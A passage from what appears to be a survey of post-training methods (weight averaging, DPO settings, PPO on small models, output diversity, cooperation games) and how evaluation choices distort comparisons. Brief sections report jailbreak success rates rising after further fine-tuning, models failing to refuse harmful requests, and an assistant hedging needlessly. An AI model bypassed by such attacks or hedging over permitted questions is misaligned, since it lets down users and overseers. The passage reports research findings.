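It is surprising that averaging works, since the average of two working networks could easily be a broken one. Lin and colleagues explain it with a simplified classifier that relies on many features (patterns it has learned to detect), each of which sometimes fails. Two models trained on different tasks rely on partly different features. If the tasks can share features, the averaged model can use both sets, so it is less vulnerable when one feature fails. In a language model, sharing should be easiest in the lower layers, which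 represent words and simple phrases. When they averaged only those layers of OpenLLaMA-3B, both the reward and the benchmark scores improved. They then gave different layers different values of α, which improved the trade-off further, and extended the results to Mistral-7B and to DPO.

Later work found that this remedy does not always work. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) averaged three 7B models with the models they came from. Only OpenThinker-7B, a reasoning model, improved, and the gain was slight. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B got worse, and the average of OpenThinker3-7B and its starting model often repeated words or numbers without reaching an answer.

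How far training moved the weights could explain the difference. Relative to the size of the original weights, the change was 1.8% for OpenThinker, just over 20% for OpenThinker3 and 87% for Qwen2.5-Coder. The two models for which averaging failed had been trained heavily on code or reasoning, so their results don't contradict Lin and colleagues' findings on preference tuning. The pattern suggests that averaging is safest when tuning has changed the weights only a little, but three models are too few to establish a threshold.

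### Base models against assistants in 2026

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, compared eight base models with the assistants made from them. The models ranged from Qwen3-0.6B to Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Each model attempted every problem 20 times, and its score, pass@20, is the share of problems it solved at least once. The table covers the models below ten billion parameters and lists the assistant's score first, then the base model's. Math-500's competition problems are harder than GSM8K's grade-school ones.

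| Assistant / base, pass@20 (%) | GSM8K, no worked examples | GSM8K, eight worked examples | Math-500, standard grader | Math-500, Math-Verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 84.8 / 86.5 | 85.8 / 83.3 | 78.0 / 75.0 | 79.0 / 73.8 |
| Llama 3B | 61.9 / 56.7 | 81.3 / 73.9 | 67.2 / 29.0 | 64.2 / 33.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 72.0 / 86.5 | 90.1 / 93.3 | 86.2 / 72.0 | 81.8 / 70.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9 / 97.7 | 96.1 / 93.0 | 73.4 / 85.8 | 83.0 / 83.0 |

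On Math-500, the pattern of 2022 has reversed. The three smallest assistants clearly beat their base models, while under Math-Verify DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.4 points above its base model and Kimi K2 scored 0.4 points below. These results are not really evidence about preference tuning, because developers now put large amounts of worked mathematics into the later training stages, and the small Qwen3 assistants were trained by distillation rather than preference tuning.

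On GSM8K without worked examples, the base model scored higher than its tuned version in seven of the eight pairs. The gap was less than two points for the 0.6B pair and 14 to 33 points for the other six. Only Llama 3B scored higher after tuning. Munjal and colleagues conclude that tuned models rely on particular prompting patterns.

However, the researchers generated the 20 attempts differently for base models and assistants. For base models, they took the 20 likeliest first tokens and continued each one by always choosing the likeliest next token. For the assistants, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and at 0.05 the samples are usually almost identical. The base models therefore had roughly 20 distinct attempts, while the assistants often had little more than one. Munjal and colleagues leave a comparison with identical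 sampling to future work.

Sampling can't be the whole explanation, because the gap mostly closed when the prompt contained eight worked examples. The assistant version of Qwen3-8B rose from 67.9% to 96.1%, while its base model fell by about five points. Kimi K2's assistant rose from 67.6% to 95.8%. Kimi K2 has a trillion parameters and is unlikely to have learned grade-school arithmetic from eight examples. The examples more likely showed it how to present an answer that the scoring program could read. The researchers had asked the assistants to reply in JSON, a strict data format, whereas the base models replied in free text, which a separate 0.6B language model searched for an answer.

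Base models also did better on most of MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations. With no worked examples in the prompt, the 0.6B base model scored 42.7% and its assistant version 30.4%, although at 8B the assistant scored higher, by 56.8% to 52.1%. The apparent leads of the two 3B base models, 23 and 33 points, are less reliable because the published table gives both models identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error.

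Munjal and colleagues also report that assistants do much worse on Math-Perturb Hard, which alters Math-500 problems so that familiar solution methods no longer work. They give these results only for the assistants, so the drop may simply mean that the new problems are harder. The size of the drop also depends on the grader. For Qwen3-14B, it was 38 points with the standard grader and 16 with Math-Verify.

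### How measurement creates or hides a difference

For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the base model and the assistant on Math-500 depended on the grader. The standard grader marked 429 of the base model's 500 answers correct, compared with 367 of the assistant's. Math-Verify marked 415 correct for each.

Munjal and colleagues checked some answers by hand to see how the grading programs handled them. In one case, a model gave the correct answer, one quarter, but wrote it as `\dfrac{1}{4}`, which prints larger than the answer key's `\frac{1}{4}`. The standard grader accepted this, but Math-Verify rejected it. In another, both programs rejected the answer C because the key had the letter in brackets with a text command. Tuning readily changes notation like this, so a model's score can rise or fall by many points with no change in its mathematical ability.

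The formatting of a question can change a model's score. The official version of Lambada is in lower case with stray spaces around the punctuation, while other versions are formatted like ordinary text. Askell and colleagues found that switching versions changed accuracy far more than adding their 4,600-word prompt did.

The chat template causes a similar problem. It is a set of markers that shows where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Assistants are trained on these markers, but a base model may not have been. Harmon and colleagues used a chat template without worked examples to test models that had been further pretrained on code, and the models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. Some stored the right answer in a variable and printed it at the end of a program, where the scoring script couldn't find it. Much of the apparent forgetting disappeared once the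 prompt included a few worked examples.

An evaluator can avoid answer extraction by comparing the probabilities a model gives each option in a multiple-choice question. This suits base models because they don't have to stop in the right place or follow a format, but it doesn't test whether an assistant would actually give the answer. The evaluator must also choose between comparing total probabilities and comparing averages per token, which can favour different options when their lengths differ. Suppose that a wrong option has five tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and the right one has twenty tokens with a probability of 0.5 each. The wrong option's total probability is about 2,500 times higher, but the right one has the higher average per token. Askell and colleagues used a third method, which compares an answer's probability after the question with its probability without the question.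 They report that this made a significant difference on their own alignment tests, where the answers varied greatly in length.

Length can also bias comparisons by human or model judges. If tuning makes answers longer and judges take length as a sign of care, the tuned model will win more often even if the extra sentences are useless. Comparing only answers of similar length is one way to check for this. InstructGPT's win over GPT-3 could partly reflect such a bias, but raters also found that the InstructGPT models followed explicit constraints more reliably. On tasks such as summarising, where everything in the answer should come from the prompt, the InstructGPT models made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

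Instructions to raters can also affect a model's style. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, the 175B InstructGPT model first explained that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it learned to hedge partly because they had told their raters to reward humility about uncertain claims. Raters can miss real differences between models too. Askell and colleagues' raters preferred the 52B model to the 13B one only 55% of the time, which the researchers attribute to the raters' limited training and incentive to finish quickly.

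### Losses that an average conceals

If tuning makes a model miss ten questions it used to get right and correctly answer ten others it used to miss, its benchmark average stays the same. These changes matter for knowledge, because learning the name of one president doesn't make up for forgetting the name of another. Harmon and colleagues therefore compared almost 30 pairs of models question by question, counting newly missed and newly correct answers separately.

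Some of these changes come from lucky guesses. Suppose a model scores 70 out of 100 on four-option questions both before and after tuning, but misses ten questions it previously got right and gets ten right that it previously missed. A random guess among four options is wrong three times as often as it is right, so 30 wrong answers imply about ten lucky guesses among the 70 correct ones. After tuning, about 30% of those ten would turn wrong by chance. Harmon and colleagues' correction subtracts these three from the ten newly missed questions, leaving a loss of seven points, and reduces the gain in the same way.

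The table gives their corrected results for three general-purpose assistants, each compared with its base model. Every cell shows the percentage of questions lost, then the percentage gained.

| Lost / gained (%) | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logic | 10.9 / 10.2 | 8.4 / 14.6 | 10.9 / 17.0 |
| Culture | 11.7 / 7.9 | 16.5 / 5.2 | 25.3 / 3.9 |
| Knowledge | 6.8 / 13.3 | 15.0 / 7.5 | 20.6 / 10.8 |
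| Mathematics with written answers | 2.5 / 14.9 | 2.6 / 18.7 | 1.6 / 11.8 |
| All categories | 8.5 / 10.5 | 8.2 / 11.0 | 10.8 / 11.4 |

In logic, the 3B model's average score fell by less than a point, but by the corrected measure, 10.9% of the questions went from right to wrong after tuning. The base model had answered 36.2% correctly by the same measure, so the model lost about three in ten of its correct answers. Similarly, Llama 3.1 8B gained 0.6 points overall, but more than a tenth of the questions went from right to wrong. The large losses in "culture" are less alarming because that category has only two tasks, one on sports and one on film recommendations.

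These results show no simple relation between model size and forgetting. Across the general Qwen2.5 models, total losses fell only from 8.5% at 3B to 6.7% at 32B, while losses in the knowledge category rose from 6.8% to 15.3%. The coding versions look more like the alignment tax of 2022, because their net losses fell as size increased: 5.6 points at 3B, 1.6 at 7B, and less than one at 14B and 32B. None of these comparisons includes a model below 3B, and all combine the effects of SFT and any later preference tuning.

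Some of the losses are probably due to random variation between samples, since a model that usually answers a question correctly will sometimes miss it. Harmon and colleagues repeated each test at least three times, and a stricter count that required two runs to agree gave similar trends. Intellect-2, a 32B model that seems to have changed very little in its last stage of training, lost 1.3% of questions and gained 1.4%. This suggests that noise is low at 32B, though smaller models may be less consistent.

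Differences in prompting are harder to rule out. The base models' prompts included worked examples, while the assistants' prompts had none and included an instruction to think step by step. On MMLU, the base models also had to answer without written reasoning, which probably inflated the assistants' gains. Harmon and colleagues caution that when an assistant misses a question its base model got right, it may still have the knowledge but the prompt no longer brings it out. They add that many of the gains probably come from better use of knowledge the base model already had.

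## Controlled tuning experiments on small models

Comparisons of released models can't separate the effects of example answers, preference data and teachers. In a controlled experiment, researchers start several runs from the same checkpoint and change one thing between them, such as the learning rate, the loss or the pairs of answers. Any difference in the results then comes from that change or from chance. Ruling out chance requires repeating the runs with different random seeds, which takes a lot of compute.

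### The Qwen3 sweep

For all five Qwen3 models, Mahadik and colleagues used the same 1.9 million example answers for SFT and the same 258,622 preference pairs for DPO, both taken from Olmo 3's training data. They started from base models, so the distillation used to make Qwen3's own small assistants does not affect the comparison. They tried each of three learning rates, which set how far each update moves the parameters, with each of three values of β. They extended this grid for sizes that seemed to need it, for a total of 70 DPO runs.

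They scored each run on eleven tests. Four are chat tests, in which a language model judges the answers. The other seven are fixed tasks with known answers: two sets of science questions, GSM8K, HellaSwag, TruthfulQA, PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and IFEval (following explicit formatting instructions). Apart from IFEval, the fixed tasks use plain text without a chat template, and most are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the answer options. This avoids much of the difficulty of extracting answers from an assistant's replies.

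At 4B, DPO's 176-point Elo gain over SFT means winning about 73% of comparisons, and the best setting's 295-point lead over the worst means winning 84.5%. If the 176 points belong to the best setting, the worst was about 119 points below the SFT model and would lose to it in about two-thirds of comparisons. The true gap between the two settings is probably somewhat narrower, because picking the highest and lowest of 16 noisy scores exaggerates it.

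The best settings for chat were not the best for fixed tasks. The table gives learning rates in millionths. Each test ranks the settings, and agreement is the average rank correlation between pairs of tests.

| Qwen3 size | Best for chat (learning rate, β) | Best for fixed tasks (learning rate, β) | Agreement among chat tests | Agreement among fixed tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6B | 8, 0.01 | 4, 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
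| 1.7B | 4, 0.02 | 8, 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.27 |
| 4B | 0.4, 0.01 | 2, 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 8B | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.01 | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| 14B | 0.4, 0.01 | 4, 0.02 | 0.63 | −0.10 |

From 4B up, the best learning rates for fixed tasks were five to ten times higher than the best rates for chat. Only at 0.6B was the best rate for chat higher. If preference tuning made answers more pleasant but reduced ability, one would expect gentler updates to do better on fixed tasks. But the best setting differs greatly from one fixed task to another, so the setting with the best average is a compromise. The averages also rank settings only within one model size, so they don't show whether a given setting beat the SFT checkpoint on a particular task such as mathematics.

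The DPO loss on held-out pairs was a poor predictor of results on both fixed tasks and chat. The setting with the lowest loss scored, on average, halfway between the best and worst settings on fixed tasks and slightly nearer the worst on chat. At 0.6B, it was the worst setting for chat. This fits the theory, since the loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely. Partial runs were more useful, because the ranking of settings after 30% of training correlated with the final ranking at 0.85 for 0.6B, 0.90 for 1.7B and 0.63 for 14B.

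How well a DPO setting worked depended on the size of the model. On the chat tests, the nine shared settings ranked in a similar order for the 0.6B and 1.7B models (a correlation of 0.70), and the three larger models also had similar rankings to one another (0.48 to 0.82), but every correlation between the two groups was negative. On all eleven tests together, the best shared setting at 1.7B was almost the worst at 4B. A developer who tunes DPO on a small model and copies the settings to a larger one could therefore do worse than by picking settings at random.

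The best setting also sometimes changed with the preference data. When Mahadik and colleagues replaced the Olmo 3 pairs with 60,000 from UltraFeedback, an older public dataset, the best of the nine settings stayed the same at 0.6B. At 8B and 14B, the best setting for each dataset was the worst for the other. However, the UltraFeedback runs had about 469 updates instead of 2,031, so the higher learning rates that suited them may simply have made up for fewer updates.

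With nine settings, two unrelated rankings will correlate at 0.7 or more, positively or negatively, about one time in twenty. The two judges' rankings correlate at 0.90 to 0.98 from 1.7B up, well above that threshold. At 0.6B the correlation is −0.27, which is weak enough that it is better read as no agreement than as opposite preferences. On Arena-Hard, one of the four chat tests, the judges still agreed moderately at 0.6B (0.53), while their Elo rankings ran in opposite directions (−0.73). Even close agreement can't rule out a bias that both judges share, such as favouring long answers.

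The rankings of the settings on Qwen3 and Llama models of similar size had correlations of 0.67 for the smallest pair (0.6B and 1B), −0.67 for the next (4B and 3B) and −0.40 at 8B. These figures suggest that settings don't carry over between families, but none of them is conclusive by the same threshold.

Each DPO setting was trained with only one seed, so a difference between two neighbouring settings could be luck. This matters less for patterns that hold across the whole grid. The conclusions about size are less secure, because each size also had only one SFT checkpoint and one pretraining run. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found that which harmful requests a safety-tuned 1B model fails to refuse depends more on its pretraining run than on the random seed of its tuning. If the effects of DPO settings also depend on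 the pretraining run, the break between 1.7B and 4B could reflect those particular Qwen3 models rather than their sizes, and repeating only the DPO runs would not settle this.

### SFT, DPO or both at 124 million parameters

Each training stage starts from the model produced by the previous one, so it is hard to isolate a stage's effect by studying a single sequence of stages. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five different paths through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. Feng and Yang tried a simpler version of this approach in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), using GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019.

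The main task was to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing, with 283,011 pairs for training and 40,430 for testing. SFT alone reached 89.87% accuracy and DPO alone 89.46%. Three rounds of SFT followed by DPO gave 89.77%, and nine rounds followed by DPO gave 90.05%. These results differ by less than 0.6 points, and each comes from a single run. The amount of training data and the use of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, mattered more. Cutting the training data by 99% lowered accuracy from 88.7% to 78.7%, and SFT with LoRA reached only 87.70%.

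Feng and Yang explain that DPO worked almost as well without SFT because the preferred answer was the correct label and the rejected one the wrong label, so the preference signal closely resembled ordinary supervision. The two losses are almost identical here. Let z be the model's score for the correct label minus its score for the wrong one. With two labels, the SFT loss is −log σ(z). The difference between the labels' log-probabilities is also z. The DPO loss printed in the paper leaves out the reference model, so it becomes −log σ(βz), which is the SFT loss with the scores multiplied by β. The paper used β = 0.2.

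The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about whether a small model can skip SFT before learning from preferences between written answers. The 0.18-point gain from adding DPO after SFT is equally hard to interpret, because a few more rounds of the same supervision at a lower learning rate might have produced it.

Their other task was closer to ordinary preference tuning. The model saw three lines of a Shakespeare sonnet and wrote the rest, and the score measured how closely its text matched the original, character by character. In the DPO pairs, Shakespeare's lines were the preferred answer and the model's own attempt was the rejected one. Two ways of choosing the pairs improved on SFT by 0.19 and 0.28 points, and a third gave no gain. These gains are no larger than the noise from sampling, since Feng and Yang found a standard deviation of 0.28 points when they sampled from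 one unchanged SFT checkpoint with 20 random seeds, with scores from 41.20 to 42.42. The experiment used only 131 training sonnets and at most 325 pairs, so the lack of a clear gain needn't mean that a 124M model is too small for DPO.

### Learning from pairs of weak answers

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the answers instead. They asked whether a model can improve by learning to prefer a weak answer over a weaker one, even if it can already write a better answer than both.

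One set of experiments used only the UltraFeedback answers written by models clearly weaker than Llama 3.2 3B. SFT on the preferred answers lowered the tuned Llama 3.2 3B's average score over eight benchmarks from 57.8 to 54.0, while DPO on the same pairs raised it from 57.8 to 59.0. For Llama 3.1 8B, SFT lowered the average from 63.9 to 56.1, and DPO raised it from 63.9 to 64.5.

A deliberately artificial experiment shows why SFT and DPO differ. The 3B model normally used 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it used 81.1, making nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs cut the number to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it at 6.1. SFT trains the model to copy the example, whereas DPO pushes it in the direction from the worse answer to the better one, and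 the pairs set no limit on how far it goes.

The same controls worked for general quality, though the effects were much smaller. Training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B raised its average from 63.9 to 64.3. SFT on its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and reversing the preference pairs lowered it to 63.2. The reversed pairs are the most important control because they rule out that any DPO training on these prompts would have helped.

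The largest test started from the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute had built its preference data with models of up to 72 billion parameters and used GPT-4o to grade the answers. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but took the preferred answers from one small Qwen2.5 model and the rejected answers from the next size down, without grading them. PopQA, in the last column, tests factual recall.

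| Model | Average of 11 tests | GSM8K | MATH | PopQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.8 | 66.2 | 41.6 | 15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5 | 77.7 | 63.1 | 15.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B after SFT | 57.2 | 76.0 | 31.2 | 29.6 |
| DPO, Qwen 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 | 79.8 | 39.9 | 29.9 |
| DPO, Qwen 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 | 83.4 | 42.6 | 31.7 |
| DPO, original Tülu 3 pairs | 63.0 | 84.2 | 42.6 | 30.3 |

The pairs from small models matched the expensive ones. The recipe also raised OLMo 2 7B's average score from 50.0 to 55.0, compared with 54.8 for that model's original preference data.

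It is harder to say whether the 8B model learned something new. On MATH, both small Qwen teachers outperformed the 8B model, so its gain could be ordinary transfer from a stronger teacher. GSM8K is a clearer test because the 1.5B model scored ten points below the 8B model there. Its answers still helped the 8B model gain almost four points. On PopQA, the teachers knew about half as many of the facts as the 8B model, which improved by at most 2.1 points, probably because it got better at recalling what it already knew.

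Across 21 datasets that paired answers from Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, from 0.5B to 72B, gains grew with the difference in quality between the two answers until the difference reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. Once the preferred answers were about as good as the 8B model's own, making them better added little. This may be because DPO mainly makes existing abilities easier to reach, since otherwise answers from a 72B teacher should help much more than answers from a 3B one. It could also mean that DPO transfers knowledge poorly. Sampling the SFT model many times on the newly solved problems would help to decide between these explanations by showing whether it could already solve them occasionally.

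Tülu 3 8B got worse when it was trained on pairs in which the preferred answer came from the 72B model and the rejected answer came from the 32B or 14B model. During training, it became less likely to produce either answer. Geng and colleagues suspect that it was learning to avoid rejected answers that were better than its own.

They also prove that learning from weak pairs can add something new, at least in logistic regression. A logistic regression classifier's parameters form a direction in a space of many dimensions, and the closer this direction is to the true one, the more often the classifier is right. Teaching a student to prefer one teacher's labels to another's moves it along the difference between the two teachers' directions. If the preferred teacher is the better one, this difference points partly towards the true direction, and with so many dimensions the rest of it rarely lines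 up with the student's own errors. A student that is right 80% of the time can therefore improve by learning from teachers that are right 70% and 60% of the time.

The gain in this example is tiny, however. If the teachers' errors are unrelated, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy from 80% to about 80.2%, and training for much longer lowers it towards 57%. The theorem proves that new learning is possible but does little to explain a six-point rise in a language model.

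Olmo 3's reasoning model showed the same contrast between SFT and DPO. Ettinger and colleagues suggest that the extra SFT did harm because the model had already trained on better answers. They also tested whether reinforcement learning made the DPO stage unnecessary. Reinforcement learning gave better results when it started from the DPO checkpoint than from the SFT checkpoint, although the SFT version nearly caught up on AIME 2025.

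### Six losses on already tuned models

Changing the loss can alter more than the skill being trained. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, gave further training to five assistants with 2 to 9 billion parameters, using data on mathematics, engineering, law and cybersecurity. They compared six methods:

- SFT
- DPO
- SFT with a KL penalty
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which adds a preference term to the SFT loss
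- conditional fine-tuning, which labels prompts as safe or unsafe
- inoculation prompting, which explicitly asks for bad behaviour in some training prompts so that the model won't show it unasked

After each run, the researchers measured the model's skill at the task and how often attempts to bypass its safety training succeeded. With 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of training, the methods left models about equally vulnerable. With several hundred thousand, vulnerability rose most after SFT and DPO. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on 800,000 tokens of GSM8K data, reached 73.5% accuracy with inoculation prompting, and 9.3% of the attempts succeeded. With ORPO, slightly fewer attempts succeeded (8.7%), but accuracy was 13.5 points lower, at 60.0%. Neither method necessarily improved the model's arithmetic, since Geng and colleagues measured the original Llama 3.1 8B assistant at 83.7% on GSM8K, though with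 a different test set-up.

The ranking of the methods is less clear when attack success rates are averaged over all training lengths. For the 8B model trained on GSM8K, ORPO had the lowest rate, 6.8%, but SFT (8.5%) and DPO (9.1%) had lower rates than inoculation prompting (10.1%) and the KL penalty (11.5%). On the other three kinds of data, all six methods fell between 10.8% and 12.4%, with error margins of almost two percentage points. An average may not show a rise late in training, but these figures don't support a general ranking of the methods.

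The comparison is also not fully controlled. Vennemeyer and colleagues describe the data as fixed, but for DPO and ORPO they included unsafe answers among the rejected ones, which SFT did not use. ORPO's advantage on GSM8K could come from this extra information rather than from its loss function. But the extra information can't fully explain the advantage, because DPO had the same kind of information and did no better than SFT.

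Long training on harmless data also changed how the 8B model answered a personality questionnaire. After 400,000 to 800,000 tokens of GSM8K data, the models trained with SFT, DPO and inoculation prompting gave more answers typical of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. ORPO and the KL penalty produced no significant change. Scores for truthfulness, toxicity and gender bias stayed mostly stable, so the change was narrower than a general decline in the model's values. All these runs used LoRA, and updating every weight might have changed the models more.

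### PPO below half a billion parameters

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. It compares the reward model's score for an answer with an estimate of the expected score, and makes tokens from better-than-expected answers more likely. Once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one leaves a narrow range, often 0.8 to 1.2, PPO stops pushing it further in that direction.

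Practitioners often regard PPO as too unstable for very small models. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, looked for the causes in five models with 70 to 410 million parameters. They trained each model separately on children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text, making 15 combinations, and found three distinct problems.

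One problem was a software fault in some versions of a common training library, which froze the LoRA parameters without warning, so training appeared to run normally but the model never changed. Merging the SFT changes into the main weights and attaching a new set of LoRA parameters fixed this. The fault is unrelated to model size, but a researcher who missed it could easily conclude that reinforcement learning has no effect on small models.

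Rounding was another problem, because the bfloat16 number format, which saves memory, keeps only two or three significant digits. PPO subtracts two log-probabilities that are often nearly equal, so much of the difference can be rounding error. It then takes the exponential to get a probability ratio, which magnifies the error. In models below 200 million parameters, some ratios exceeded a million within the first few updates. Using 32-bit numbers throughout PPO training prevented this.

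Extreme rewards could also push a model into writing nonsense. Haque and colleagues rescaled the rewards and capped them at three standard deviations, skipped any batch whose average ratio was above 5, and restored the previous weights whenever an update produced an invalid number. With these safeguards, all 15 runs finished without collapsing.

They compared the safeguards with simpler set-ups only on Pythia-70M with the children's stories. The default set-up left the reward unchanged, and training failed in the first batch when they unfroze the LoRA parameters without adding a reference model. The full method, with the safeguards, completed all 250 steps, but the reward still fell slightly, by 0.075.

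Reward rose by a statistically significant amount in three of the 15 runs and fell significantly in one. The 360M model improved on both stories and Wikipedia text, while the 410M model improved on stories but got worse on Wikipedia text. Haque and colleagues propose that PPO works only if the SFT model is already fluent, with a perplexity below 20. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, and at a value of 20 the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

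The idea is plausible, since a model's answers will get similar rewards if they are all about equally bad. But the threshold comes from the same 15 runs it is meant to explain, and the type of text explains them nearly as well. Of the eight runs that started below a perplexity of 20, five gained more than 0.2 in reward. The other three were all on news articles, where none of the five models improved.

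The reward model also learned to detect damaged text rather than what people like, because the researchers made its preference pairs by taking good text and cutting it short, shuffling its sentences or swapping in a passage from elsewhere. They calculated the reported win rates, of up to 59.9%, from this same model's scores, and no people or independent judges compared the answers. A higher score could therefore reflect better writing or only a better fit to the reward model.

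## Released checkpoints and the stage at which behaviour changes

Few researchers can afford to repeat a developer's whole training sequence, but some developers publish a checkpoint of the model after each stage. The Allen Institute for AI did this for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 (which it built on Meta's Llama 3.1), and Hugging Face did it for SmolLM2-1.7B. Anyone can run the same test on these checkpoints to see whether a change came during SFT, during preference tuning or later.

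*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) reports the accuracy of Tülu 3.1 8B at three points in its training. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Tülu 3.1 8B, accuracy (%) | Base | After SFT | After DPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 32.4 | 65.9 | 82.2 |
| Math-500 | 15.7 | 30.6 | 45.1 |
| MMLU | 41.5 | 60.4 | 63.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25.3 | 33.8 | 39.7 |

SFT supplied 85% of the total gain on MMLU but only half of it on Math-500. Some of the SFT gain probably comes from a change of format. The gain measured at each stage also depends on the test set-up. Geng and colleagues measured an 8-point gain on GSM8K from DPO for the closely related Tülu 3 8B, which is half the gain in this table.

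Comparisons of released checkpoints are still observational, because each stage changes both the data and the method. The order of the stages is also fixed. SFT comes first, so it has the most behaviour to change, and DPO can only change what remains.

### Variety of output

Tuned models tend to give similar answers each time someone asks the same question, and people often blame RLHF for this. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured the effect with the branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step:

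B = exp(H/N)

Here H is the entropy of the model's answers to a prompt (a measure of how unpredictable they are) and N is their length in tokens. A model that always chooses among four equally likely tokens has a branching factor of 4. If it always gives one token a 90% chance and another 10%, the branching factor is 1.38. Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor from 50 sampled answers per prompt, at a temperature of 1 and with the least likely tokens excluded.

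On a story-writing task, SFT cut the branching factor of OLMo 2 7B by 42.3% and DPO cut it by 20.5%. In the 13B model, DPO made the larger cut, 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. Each model's ranking is the same whether DPO's cut is measured from the base model or the SFT model. Two models are too few to show that size explains the difference, and Yang and colleagues suggest that the training recipe matters too.

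They also tested a public series of checkpoints from two open-source projects, RLHFlow and OpenRLHF. The branching factor fell from 4.05 in the base model to 2.35 after SFT and 2.17 after either DPO or PPO. If these values held at every token, the effective number of different 20-token openings would fall from about 1.4 trillion to 26 million, then to 5 million. Variety fell less with a version of DPO that repeatedly collects new preferences on the model's latest answers.

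Narrower output can raise a benchmark score without adding knowledge. Yang and colleagues tested the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. When they made sampling more random, the base version's score fell from 54.0% to 37.0%. The assistant version's score fell only from 63.0% to 50.5%, because it had fewer poor tokens to sample. Its lead therefore grew from 9 points to 13.5, although neither model had changed.

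The branching factor counts two wordings of the same idea as variety. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, compared the meaning of answers instead. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests, used another model to turn each answer into a vector, and averaged the cosine similarity between pairs, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Olmo 3 7B scored 0.790 after SFT, 0.822 after DPO and 0.831 after RLVR. Tülu 3.1 8B scored 0.706, 0.802 and 0.807 at the same stages.

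Fortier and colleagues conclude that answers are already much alike after SFT and that the later stages add little. This describes Olmo 3 better than Tülu, where DPO closed about a third of the remaining distance to 1. Mostly the same requests produced the most uniform answers from one stage to the next, so later training seems to strengthen an existing pattern.

This comparison leaves out base models because they need special prompts to answer such requests, so it can't show how much of the similarity SFT created. Fortier and colleagues tested three base models separately, asking for metaphors on five topics. With a plain opening, Llama 3.1 8B compared time to many different things, including a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers began the prompt with "Sure! Happy to help.", it called time a river in 87% of its metaphors. Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B most often called time a thief, in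 85% and 76% of cases.

A training experiment on Llama 3.1 8B pointed the same way. Fortier and colleagues added one metaphor per topic to a small SFT dataset. When the metaphor used the comparison the model already favoured, that comparison appeared in 48–92% of the model's later metaphors. The model didn't learn an odd comparison, such as time as a sandwich, from one example. For time, it needed five to seven copies. They conclude that SFT can reveal and amplify a preference from pretraining but not introduce one, although the result with repeated copies shows that this limit isn't absolute.

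The base models' choice of metaphor also depended heavily on topic and prompt. For nostalgia, the most common comparison made up only 16–31% of metaphors. When the prompt contained less conventional examples, the share of metaphors comparing time to a river fell to 27%, and most of the rest were spread over 26 other comparisons. A base model can therefore be varied or repetitive depending on the prompt, and SFT appears to make repetition the default.

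### Cooperation in repeated games

Stage-wise comparisons can also cover behaviour that no benchmark rewards. In *COOPSHIFT*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) had copies of the same checkpoint play one another for 200 rounds in seven games. In the public-goods game, for example, each player keeps a point or contributes it to a pool, and the game multiplies the pool and divides it equally among the players. Everyone does better if all players contribute than if none do, but each player gains by keeping their point.

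They tested a base, an SFT and a later checkpoint from each of seven model lineages. Six of the lineages have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the seventh is SmolLM2-1.7B. The later checkpoint had been trained with DPO, RLHF or, in the mathematics model DeepSeekMath-7B, another form of reinforcement learning. The players saw either the last two rounds or the last forty.

Across the six games with two options, the longer history lowered cooperation by an average of 1.2 percentage points in the base models, 8.1 after SFT and 10.9 after the later stage. About 70% of the increase in this effect came with SFT, and the 95% confidence interval for the later stage's contribution includes zero. In six of the seven lineages (all but Nemotron-Cascade-8B), SFT changed the effect of history more than the later stage did.

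For SmolLM2-1.7B, the longer history did not change the base model's cooperation rate, but it lowered the rate by 16.1 points after SFT and 18.1 points after DPO. The table gives the model's cooperation rates with forty rounds visible, averaged over different payoffs.

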